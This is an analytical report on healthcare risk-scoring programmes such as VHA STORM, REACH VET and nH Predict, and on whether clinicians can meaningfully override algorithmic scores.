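The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, has required staff to review patients with high risk scores. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. Veterans, especially those with opioid prescriptions, have these events at about twice the rate of the general population, according to PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

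In March 2018, the VHA ordered its medical centres to review every patient whom STORM rated as "very high" risk, at first the top 1%. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. Each medical centre named a pharmacist, doctor or nurse manager to oversee the reviews. A team of clinicians from several disciplines looked at the patient's risk factors and prescriptions and decided whether to do more, such as referring the patient to a pain specialist or prescribing naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. The team recorded the review in a standard note. At the VHA's Orlando hospital, clinical pharmacists led the reviews.

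The VHA also ran an experiment in which it extended the "very high" label from the top 1% of patients to the top 5%, choosing at random which medical centres would change first. Staff could already see every patient's score on the dashboard, so for patients between the top 1% and the top 5%, the change added only the label and the duty to review. The trial included 44,042 of these patients at 140 medical centres.

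The mandate raised the share of patients with a documented review from 4.2% to 29.8%. Seven in ten patients whose cases staff had to review still had no documented review during about four months of follow-up. Patients under the mandate also received an average of 0.5 more safety measures, such as a naloxone kit or a suicide safety plan. About 12.2% of patients had a recorded overdose, accident, suicide-related event or similar harm, both with and without the mandate.

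The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. The raw death rate was 6.9% with the mandate and 6.7% without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, hospitals and months, the odds of death were 22% lower with the mandate (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%). The researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial began.

A rough calculation suggests that the reviews can't account for a reduction of this size. If the adjusted result is right, about 8.7% of patients would have died without the mandate, instead of 6.9%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. But the mandate increased the share of patients reviewed by only 25.6 points. For the extra reviews to explain the whole difference, they would have had to lower the death rate among the patients who got them by:

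1.8 / 0.256 ≈ 7 percentage points

If these patients' risk was average, that would mean preventing about 80% of their deaths within four months. The "very high" label may have led clinicians to take more care without documenting a review, but the true effect on deaths is probably much smaller than 22%, if there is one.

### When a mandate may cause harm

A later analysis of the same trial, *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023), found a result in the opposite direction among 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (addiction to opioids). Their odds of dying within 90 days were 74% higher at medical centres that had to review the top 5% (95% confidence interval 6% to 187%). Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were nearly six times as high (confidence interval about two to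 19 times).

One possible explanation is that clinicians who had to act on a high-risk patient stopped the prescription, and patients then went through withdrawal or turned to illegal drugs. The evidence is inconclusive. The analysis classified patients by where they received their diagnosis, so it included people whose cases nobody had reviewed. The researchers chose the subgroup without later prescriptions after the trial, and the interval is wide because the numbers were small. But the possibility is serious enough that a mandate to review patients on opioids should come with guidance on continuing or slowly reducing a prescription and quick access to addiction treatment.

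The VHA also tested whether the threat of consequences made the mandate work better. It warned a randomly chosen half of the medical centres that they would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and oversight if they completed fewer than 97% of required reviews within six months. The other half received the same order without this warning. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, found no difference in opioid-related harms or deaths between the two groups, but patients were more likely to get a review at the centres that had received no warning.

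The stricter order did not produce more reviews, which the researchers had not expected. The warning may have discouraged staff because the 97% target seemed far out of reach, but this is a guess. An organisation that wants more reviews may do better to give staff time for them.

### Mandatory outreach for suicide risk

The VHA's suicide prevention programme, REACH VET, covers far fewer patients and divides the work more clearly. Each month, a model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. According to slides published by ISCTM, a society for clinical trial methods, a REACH VET coordinator checks the dashboard, identifies and notifies the clinician responsible for each patient, and documents this. The mental health or primary care clinician then re-evaluates the patient's care, considers improvements, contacts the patient and records these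 steps.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports how often staff completed each step. The last row combines its figures for attempted and successful outreach.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the patient | 87% | 98% |
| Clinician acknowledged the patient | 51% | 91% |
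| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% |
| Clinician tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% |
| Clinician reached the patient | 32% | 61% |

These rates are much higher than STORM's. REACH VET flags about one patient in 1,000, so a clinician rarely has more than one or two to consider. A coordinator also knows which clinician hasn't responded. *Impact of Implementation Facilitation on the REACH VET Clinical Program for Veterans* describes how the VHA sent outside help to 23 facilities that missed their targets.

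Nobody randomised REACH VET, and its patients would have improved somewhat without it because of regression to the mean. McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by running the same model on records from before the programme began, and by comparing top-tier patients with those just below the threshold in both periods. The share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed as follows between the six months before a patient was identified and the six months after:

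| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before REACH VET existed | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With REACH VET | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The extra reduction with REACH VET is 2 percentage points. Adjusting for age and sex raises it to 5 points, a surprisingly large change for such a simple adjustment, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The programme's patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

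In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years and found that the programme had no clear effect on suicide or on deaths from all causes. After 12 months, the estimated suicide risk was 25% higher with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 67% higher. Suicide is so rare, even in this group, that detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1.4 million patients.

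*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that the model missed 98.1% of patients who died by suicide. Even if clinicians had saved every patient it flagged, they would have prevented only about 2% of these deaths. Requiring clinicians to complete more of the steps can't raise that limit, so the VHA would need a better model, or a lower threshold for flagging patients and many more staff.

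### The score, the obligation and the service

These programmes changed different things, so comparing their results doesn't show the effect of a stronger obligation to act. The next table shows what the comparison patients or clinics already had and what each programme added.

| Programme | Already in place | Added |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Payments to practices | Scores, training, duty to review the top 0.5% |
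| Pennsylvania cancer clinics | Training, weekly performance emails | List of high-risk patients, reminder texts, different emails |
| UCLA | Ordinary primary care | Scores, assigned staff, regular contact |
| STORM, top 1% to 5% | Scores on a dashboard | "Very high" label, duty to review |
| REACH VET | Ordinary VHA care | Scores, coordinator, duty to re-evaluate and contact |

STORM comes closest to isolating the effect of requiring staff to review patients, because the scores were available throughout. The requirement clearly changed what staff did, but it is much less certain that patients benefited. UCLA had the most encouraging effect on hospital admissions, but it introduced the score and the extra support together. Calling equally sick patients chosen by a simple rule, such as two emergency visits in a year, might have worked just as well.

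To learn what the score itself contributes, a programme has to give the same service to patients chosen in different ways. The Waymark comparison of ranking by risk and by expected benefit did this, though without random assignment. To learn what the obligation and the service contribute, an organisation could divide its clinics at random into four groups:

1. Clinics with no scores.
2. Clinics with scores that staff may use as they like.
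3. Clinics with the same scores and a duty to review every high-risk patient.
4. Clinics with the scores, the duty and a care manager who has free places.

Comparing the first and second groups would show the effect of the score, comparing the second and third would show the effect of the obligation, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of the service. Few organisations have enough clinics for all three, but most could make one of these comparisons. The protocol *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* takes this approach to prompts in cancer care, randomly assigning them to clinicians, patients, both or neither so that researchers can measure the effects of clinician and patient prompts separately.

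Until there are more trials like this, the support patients receive deserves at least as much attention as the requirement that staff act, because making staff deliver support more reliably won't help if the support doesn't work. Snooks and colleagues cite a review of 36 case management programmes for patients at risk of hospital admission, which found no reduction in the patients' use of services.

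### Software that phones the patient

An AI agent that phones patients removes the step where a person decides whether to call. The programme sets a risk threshold, the software phones everyone above it, and a nurse hears about a patient only if the conversation triggers an escalation. Results from the VHA or UCLA are hard to apply here, because staff in those programmes spoke to patients themselves and could notice problems that nobody had planned for.

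The escalation rules therefore matter. A rule can respond to something the patient reports, such as chest pain or running out of medicine, to a request to speak to a person, or to an answer the software can't interpret. Patients who play down their symptoms are the hardest to catch. Ruth might say she is "a bit puffed", while a nurse on the phone would hear her stop for breath mid-sentence.

Supervising only the escalated calls is not enough. Suppose the software calls 1,000 patients, 50 of whom need a nurse. It escalates 140 calls, including those to 45 of the 50. The nurse who takes the escalated calls will see that 95 of the patients did not need her, and may conclude that the software is too cautious. The five patients it missed are among the 860 whose calls no person heard. If she listened to a random 100 of these calls, she would more likely than not find none of the five. She would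 learn more by also checking which of the 860 patients went to hospital in the following week.

The number of nurses limits the programme. Software can phone 10,000 patients as easily as 500, but at the same 14% escalation rate, nurses would have to respond to 1,400 patients. The programme should set its threshold according to how many escalations the nurses can answer promptly, including at night if the software calls then. Someone on duty also needs the authority to stop the calls.

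The number of calls completed and patients' ratings of them, which a vendor can easily report, don't show whether the calls were safe or useful. An independent evaluation would have clinicians who don't work for the vendor judge a sample of calls without knowing which ones the software escalated. It would also randomly assign some patients to get a call from a nurse instead, and use hospital records to compare the two groups' outcomes.

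## Pressures that keep staff from overriding the tool

Most of the programmes described so far let staff override a risk score, but staff may rarely do so. A nurse may not notice that a score is wrong. If she does notice, she may still accept it because overriding it takes longer, counts against her targets or exposes her to blame if the patient does badly. Better information can help her notice errors, but it won't change much if she already knows the score is wrong and accepts it anyway.

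### Failing to notice an error

Accepting a score without enough checking (automation bias) leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the tool gave no warning, as when a care manager never opens a patient's chart because the score is low. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when a nurse enrols a high-scoring patient whose chart shows that he has moved into a nursing home. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research which found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on tools too much, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them more careful. It also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even when it would help.

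*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of wrong advice on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI, 73% of the diagnoses were correct. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a model that the researchers deliberately biased lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting what the model had relied on, but this did not clearly help them spot the bias.

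Training may not be enough to stop staff from following a tool's wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, and the other half received the same kind of advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors who got the altered advice were free to ignore it, but they scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

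Both experiments used written cases, so nobody's health depended on the answers, and the doctors couldn't examine the patient or phone a relative. The experiments also tested diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer to find, whereas a risk score is a forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasting, so care managers may be more sceptical of a risk score than these doctors were of diagnostic advice. Still, the experiments show that clinicians can follow bad advice even when they have the information to reject it.

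Some hospital leaders have stopped relying on human vigilance. In the Becker's Hospital Review article *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there aren't enough of them. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says that doctors will not check every AI-written summary, and that a person matters most where someone has to act, such as by giving fluids to a patient who is getting worse. Relying less on human checks seems reasonable where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. It is less reassuring when the tool decides who gets care, because the person who acts on the score may be the only one able to see that it is wrong.

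### Time, paperwork and blame

Disagreeing with a tool usually takes more work than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI tool has flagged probable cancer. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. To override it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, her decision will have harmed the patient.

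Overriding the tool takes extra work, which can limit overrides even when nobody discourages them. For example, an insurer's case manager might spend four minutes on a case when she agrees with the tool but 20 when she overrides it, because she then has to read the therapy notes, phone the facility and write a justification.

| Cases per day | Minutes left if she agrees with every score | Most overrides she has time for | Share of cases |
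|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 320 | 20 | 50% |
| 80 | 160 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 5% |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the tool is wrong about 10% of patients, a case manager who has 100 cases a day and can make only five overrides has to let at least half of the errors pass, however good her judgement is. If an override took 12 minutes instead of 20, she could make ten a day. Kaiser's pilot did something similar when it replaced a long checklist with a short note. An organisation can also ask staff for a brief reason when they agree with the score, so that they can't avoid paperwork by agreeing.

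Fear of blame also discourages overrides. If a nurse lowers a patient's risk tier and the patient is then hospitalized, the record shows that she overrode the tool. She is less likely to be blamed if the tool's score was too low and she accepted it, because everyone expected her to accept the score. She may therefore accept a score she thinks is probably wrong, especially if her manager reviews overrides but not agreements.

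Legal and medical writers have criticised organisations for relying on individual clinicians in this way. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI depends too much on having a clinician review each recommendation. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a viewpoint article in The Lancet, calling this kind of oversight "symbolic reassurance". They argue that constraints on clinicians prevent them from seriously questioning a tool's output, and that the individual ends up responsible for problems the institution created. Their argument draws on social theory and earlier studies, so it doesn't establish how often reviews are only symbolic. However, the time calculation suggests that symbolic reviews would be common wherever caseloads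 are high.

### nH Predict

The best-known dispute about these pressures concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient leaving hospital will need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. naviHealth, the company behind the tool, manages these stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare in which private companies provide the benefits. It began managing them for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

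nH Predict compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. That description comes from HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a newsletter critical of insurers. Patients and families who are suing UnitedHealth Group say that the tool also produces a target discharge date, as the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports.

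UnitedHealth Group described the roles of naviHealth's staff in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). naviHealth has about 2,000 case managers, whom it calls care coordinators. They are licensed health professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. About 460 handle requests for care that hasn't started, and 1,500 follow patients already in a facility. A case manager may approve care but not deny it. If she can't establish that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who reviews the patient's records and decides. According to the filing, nH Predict only helps staff and families plan.

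As written, these rules favour the patient, because a case manager can extend a stay alone but needs a doctor to end coverage. The lawsuit and press reports describe pressure in the other direction. STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The complaint, citing STAT, alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, whether or not patients needed more care (Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*). UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of the plaintiffs' allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

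A 1% target would leave little room for judgement. Suppose a case manager follows 50 patients and the tool projects a total of 850 days for them, so that 1% is 8.5 days. If one patient with a slow-healing fracture stays ten days longer than projected, the case manager misses the target unless other patients leave early. A target applied to each patient separately would be stricter, because 1% of a 17-day stay is about four hours.

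Even if a doctor decided every denial, as the company says, the tool could still have driven many of them, as the plaintiffs claim. Suppose doctors deny half of the cases they receive. If a case manager uses her own judgement and refers ten of every 100 patients, the doctors will deny five. If she instead refers all 40 who have passed their projected discharge date, the doctors will deny 20. They might deny a smaller share of the 40, since more of those patients would clearly need to stay, but the forecast would still have affected how many people risked denial, and the doctors' signatures wouldn't show that.

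Medical directors also need enough time to disagree with a referral. There are about 16 case managers for each medical director. If every case manager referred one case a day, a director would have about half an hour per case. If each referred three, the director would have about ten minutes to read each record and decide whether the patient could safely go home.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered says UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that he had the fractures, that appeals were made on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it does not accept that the tool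 was responsible.

### What the appeals show

HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the lawsuit's often-repeated 90% error rate for nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. It adds that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, appeals confirmed that about two denials in every 1,000 were wrong. The figures don't show how many of the other 998 were wrong. The 90% figure also describes coverage decisions rather than the tool's accuracy, which depends on how closely its projected stays match the time patients need.

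The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The review covered 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for nursing-home care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Across all the insurers, patients appealed 18% of denials. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

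If patients appealed naviHealth's denials at that average rate, 1,000 requests would have led to:

- 140 denials
- about 25 appeals, of which insurers reversed about 24
- about 115 denials that nobody appealed

Insurers later judged at least 24 of the 140 denials (17%) to be wrong. The share of wrong denials among the other 115 is unknown. It is probably below 97%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because they include new information. But if even a quarter were wrong, that would be about 29 mistakes, more than the appeals corrected.

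UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the denials that were appealed, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If an organisation reverses nearly every challenged decision, its first reviewers are probably missing information or applying the wrong standard. However, this figure doesn't show that nH Predict caused the problem, because it concerns admissions rather than decisions to end a stay, and the inspector general was not testing the tool.

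A Senate investigation had already found that, between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS denied requests for care after a hospital stay far more often than requests for other care, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). The association's members have an interest in getting such requests approved. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) says the Senate report also found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care more than doubled after it started using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare introduced the two together, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

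### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth Group because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The company's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is now about whether the company kept that promise, so the plaintiffs could lose even if the forecasts were often wrong.

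In March 2026, the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. The company also had to produce records of how case managers and medical directors had been evaluated and paid since November 2017. These records may show whether a 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it. The company did not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. Elkins did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

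The case has not gone to trial. In the most recent ruling, on 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). In its amended answer three days later, the company pointed out that the court had not certified a class, a step that would let the plaintiffs represent other members.

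### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Since Lokken's stay, the federal government and several states have clarified how a person must review a denial. The Medicare Advantage rules below took effect in 2024, and CMS guidance that February explained how they apply to algorithms. California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, and Arizona's HB 2175 followed in July 2026. The description of HB 2175's requirements here comes from Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by a company that sells software to health plans.

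| Rule | Who must review a denial on medical grounds | What the reviewer or insurer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules and guidance | A doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise | Consider the patient's own history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes; reassess the patient before ending care, instead of relying only on a predicted length of stay |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional | Consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances; software may not deny, delay or change care |
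| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director | Review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from elsewhere |

The state laws probably can't help most people in Lokken's position. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, which is also why Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims. The two laws matter mainly to people with other kinds of insurance.

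All three rules specify who must make the decision, and they also require the reviewer or insurer to consider the individual patient. Arizona explicitly requires independent judgement. A doctor who signs without reading the record doesn't meet that standard, but the signature doesn't show whether the doctor read it. In a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna over a different system, the plaintiffs allege that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a doctor signed off on each denial without having time to consider the patient. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent three million members.

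To show that a review met these rules, an insurer would need to know what the doctor saw, how long she spent on the case and why she made her decision. Knight points out that many insurers can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a case, but far fewer can reconstruct the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. Her company has an interest in saying so, but the problem is real, because a patient's record in a nursing facility changes every day and a later copy may include therapy notes that the doctor didn't have when she denied care.

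Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary on what a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The denial rules mainly cover authority. None of them sets a minimum time per case or bans targets for how often reviewers agree with a forecast, so an insurer could give its doctors full authority to challenge a forecast without giving them time to do so.

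The rules also do little for patients left off a care management list because of a risk score. If Ruth's score is too low, her insurer has not denied a request for care, because nobody made one. She receives no letter, has nothing to appeal and probably never learns that the programme exists. Only the organisation can check on the person who reviewed her score.

### Screeners who departed from wrong scores

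People don't always follow a tool when it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

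A technical fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, often a zero where the county's records had a different value. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been, so they could compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores in real cases.

Staff investigated 66% of all reports that appeared to have a removal score of 18 or more, but only 57% of those whose correct score was below 18. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that score range. Staff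 had therefore picked out families whom the social workers judged to need help.

The hotline staff had information that the faulty model lacked. They heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct where the model had received zeros. They had also learned to do the job before there was a score. Reading the records and forming their own view was enough, even if they didn't realise that a score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff who start after such a tool arrives may not develop the same skill.

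Staff did less well when scores were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they were not noticeably less likely to investigate these reports, and they still investigated most of the reports that the fault had wrongly pushed above the cut-off. The study also compares staff decisions with the score the model would have given with correct inputs, which could also be wrong. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the inputs were fine but the model predicted cost instead of illness. A doctor there could read the whole chart without finding anything that contradicted the score.

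Overriding the tool was also fairly easy in Allegheny County. Staff had to persuade a supervisor only when they wanted to drop a high-scoring report. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, a naviHealth case manager who kept patients longer than projected risked her job. The Allegheny results suggest that experienced staff can correct many errors when they have the records, the time and a workable way to disagree, but the results provide little evidence about staff who could lose their jobs for disagreeing.

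### Testing whether overrides are possible in practice

An organisation can check for nominal review, where someone signs off without really judging the case, using data that it mostly already has. No single measure is enough, because each sign has other possible explanations.

| Measure | Sign of nominal review | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate by reviewer | One reviewer almost never overrides, although colleagues with similar cases do | She has reviewed too few cases to tell |
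| Direction of overrides | Staff often shorten the projected stay but rarely extend it | The tool's forecasts are too long |
| Review time | Staff sign faster than anyone could read the record | The reviewer already knew the patient |
| Outcomes | Patients do badly after staff accept scores that the chart contradicted | The patient's condition changed after the review |
| Reversals on appeal | The organisation reverses most denials that patients challenge | The appeals included new information |
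| Test cases with altered scores | Staff accept wrong scores as often as correct ones | Nothing in the record revealed the error |

Differences between reviewers are more informative than the whole team's override rate, provided the organisation assigns cases at random. Suppose the team overrides 8% of scores. A reviewer who overrides at that rate has a 19% chance of making no overrides in 20 cases, so a count of zero means little. In 100 cases, the chance is about 1 in 4,000, so if a reviewer makes none, her manager should ask why. She may not know that she is allowed to disagree with the score, or she may have been criticised for doing so.

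Review time should run from when the reviewer opens the record to when she signs, and the log should show which documents she opened. Staff who know someone is timing them can leave a chart open while they do something else, so it also helps to read a sample of their written reasons. A reason that mentions a patient's swollen ankles or the stairs at her house is better evidence of judgement than a standard phrase that would fit any patient.

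To judge outcomes, the organisation has to follow patients whose scores staff accepted as well as those whose scores they overrode. Otherwise it will learn about mistaken overrides but not about the errors that staff let through, which will make overriding look riskier than it is. For a nursing-home forecast, useful outcomes include falls and returns to hospital soon after discharge. Insurers should also ask doctors who weren't involved in the original decisions to review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. In the earlier calculation, nobody appealed 115 of the 140 denials.

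The fault in Allegheny County's tool accidentally tested whether staff would follow wrong scores, and an organisation can run a similar test deliberately. Reviewers would assess closed cases at their normal pace and workload, with the scores altered in a few. The cases are closed, so no patient can lose care because of the test. If reviewers accept 90% of the correct scores and 88% of the altered ones, their review is catching almost nothing. If they accept 90% of the correct scores but only 40% of the altered ones, they are catching many of the errors.

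The results still won't show why staff accept scores they could have challenged. The organisation can find out more by changing one pressure at a time, for example by dropping a target in a random half of its teams or by cutting caseloads from 100 a day to 80. If reviewers override more of the wrong scores when they have fewer cases, lack of time was part of what had stopped them.

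## What users can see about the model's performance

A care manager with the time and authority to override a risk score still has to decide how far to trust it. Her screen may show plenty of information about the score, but most of it doesn't help her decide.

### Reasons, data and track record

Suppose a care manager opens a patient's record and sees a 16% risk of hospital admission. The software could also show the reasons for the score, details of the data behind it, or how well the model has performed for local patients.

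| Information | What the care manager might see | What she can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the score | Heart failure, diabetes, two emergency visits since spring | Whether the model used facts that are true of Ruth |
| Data behind it | Insurance claims up to May, clinic records up to last night | Whether anything recent or important is missing |
| Track record | Of 200 local patients with scores near 16%, 31 went into hospital | Whether a score of 16% really means a risk of about 16% |

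Software usually produces the reasons by calculating how far each fact moved the patient's score from the average. In a simple invented model, the average patient has a 10% risk. Ruth's heart failure adds 4 percentage points, her emergency visits add 3, and her good attendance at appointments subtracts 1, which gives 16%. These numbers show how the model calculated her score, but they would be the same whether 8% or 30% of patients like Ruth went into hospital. Finding the actual rate requires counting how many of those patients did.

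The reasons listed with a score help care managers catch mistakes in the data. If the list includes dialysis and Ruth has never had it, her care manager can discount the score. The reasons are less reliable as a guide to what causes the risk. Missed appointments, for example, may raise a patient's score because people who miss them are often too ill to travel, in which case rebooking won't do much to keep the patient out of hospital.

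Showing the reasons for a score can also make a bad score look convincing. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have listed each patient's real diagnoses and past spending, and a doctor would have found nothing wrong with the list, because the problem was the label, which was cost rather than health need. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw what a biased model had relied on were not clearly better at spotting the bias.

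A model with complete, current information about Ruth can still predict badly because it learned from patients unlike her. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) describe research on schizophrenia treatment in which models predicted well where they were developed but little better than chance elsewhere. They recommend checking a model's performance locally and repeatedly.

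A local track record shows a care manager how often patients with high scores go into hospital, which is what she needs to know when she reviews a score, but it doesn't show whether care management keeps those patients out. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can still predict accurately after patients have stopped benefiting from its use, for example because staff no longer act on its alerts.

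### What a care manager learns from experience

Care managers remember what happened to their patients, so they form their own view of how good the model is. Suppose 14 of the 40 flagged patients in one care manager's caseload go into hospital within a year, an observed PPV of 35%. Because she has so few patients, the 95% interval (a range of true values reasonably consistent with her count) is wide, from about 22% to 50%. She can't tell from these patients whether the model is right about one flagged patient in four or almost half.

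A care manager probably wouldn't notice if the model got worse. If its true PPV fell from 35% to 25%, she would expect 10 of her next 40 flagged patients to be admitted, instead of 14. But she would still see 14 or more about one time in ten by chance, and if the model hadn't changed, she would see 10 or fewer about one time in eight. If ten care managers pooled their results, they would have 400 patients, and the 95% confidence interval around 35% would narrow to about 30% to 40%.

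The care manager can't estimate sensitivity from her caseload, however many flagged patients she has, because she never sees admissions among patients the model didn't flag. In the invented population of 10,000, the model flagged 500 people and missed 830 who were admitted to hospital. Her 40 patients are 8% of those flagged, and 8% of the missed patients is about 66. Since 14 of her own patients were admitted, sensitivity is 14/80, or about 17%. If her share of the missed patients were 20 instead of 66, sensitivity would be 14/34, or about 41%, but her caseload would look the same.

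Even the count of 14 may be wrong. Patients at UW Health stayed in care management for about six months on average, so a care manager might never hear about an admission ten months after the score. She might also miss an admission to a hospital outside her health system. If her work keeps a patient out of hospital, a correct prediction will look like a false alarm.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A developer's performance figures come from many more patients than one care manager could follow, but they may not hold at a particular hospital. The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, whose electronic health record many American hospitals use. Hundreds of them adopted the model, which gives each inpatient a score that staff can use to trigger an alert.

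Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

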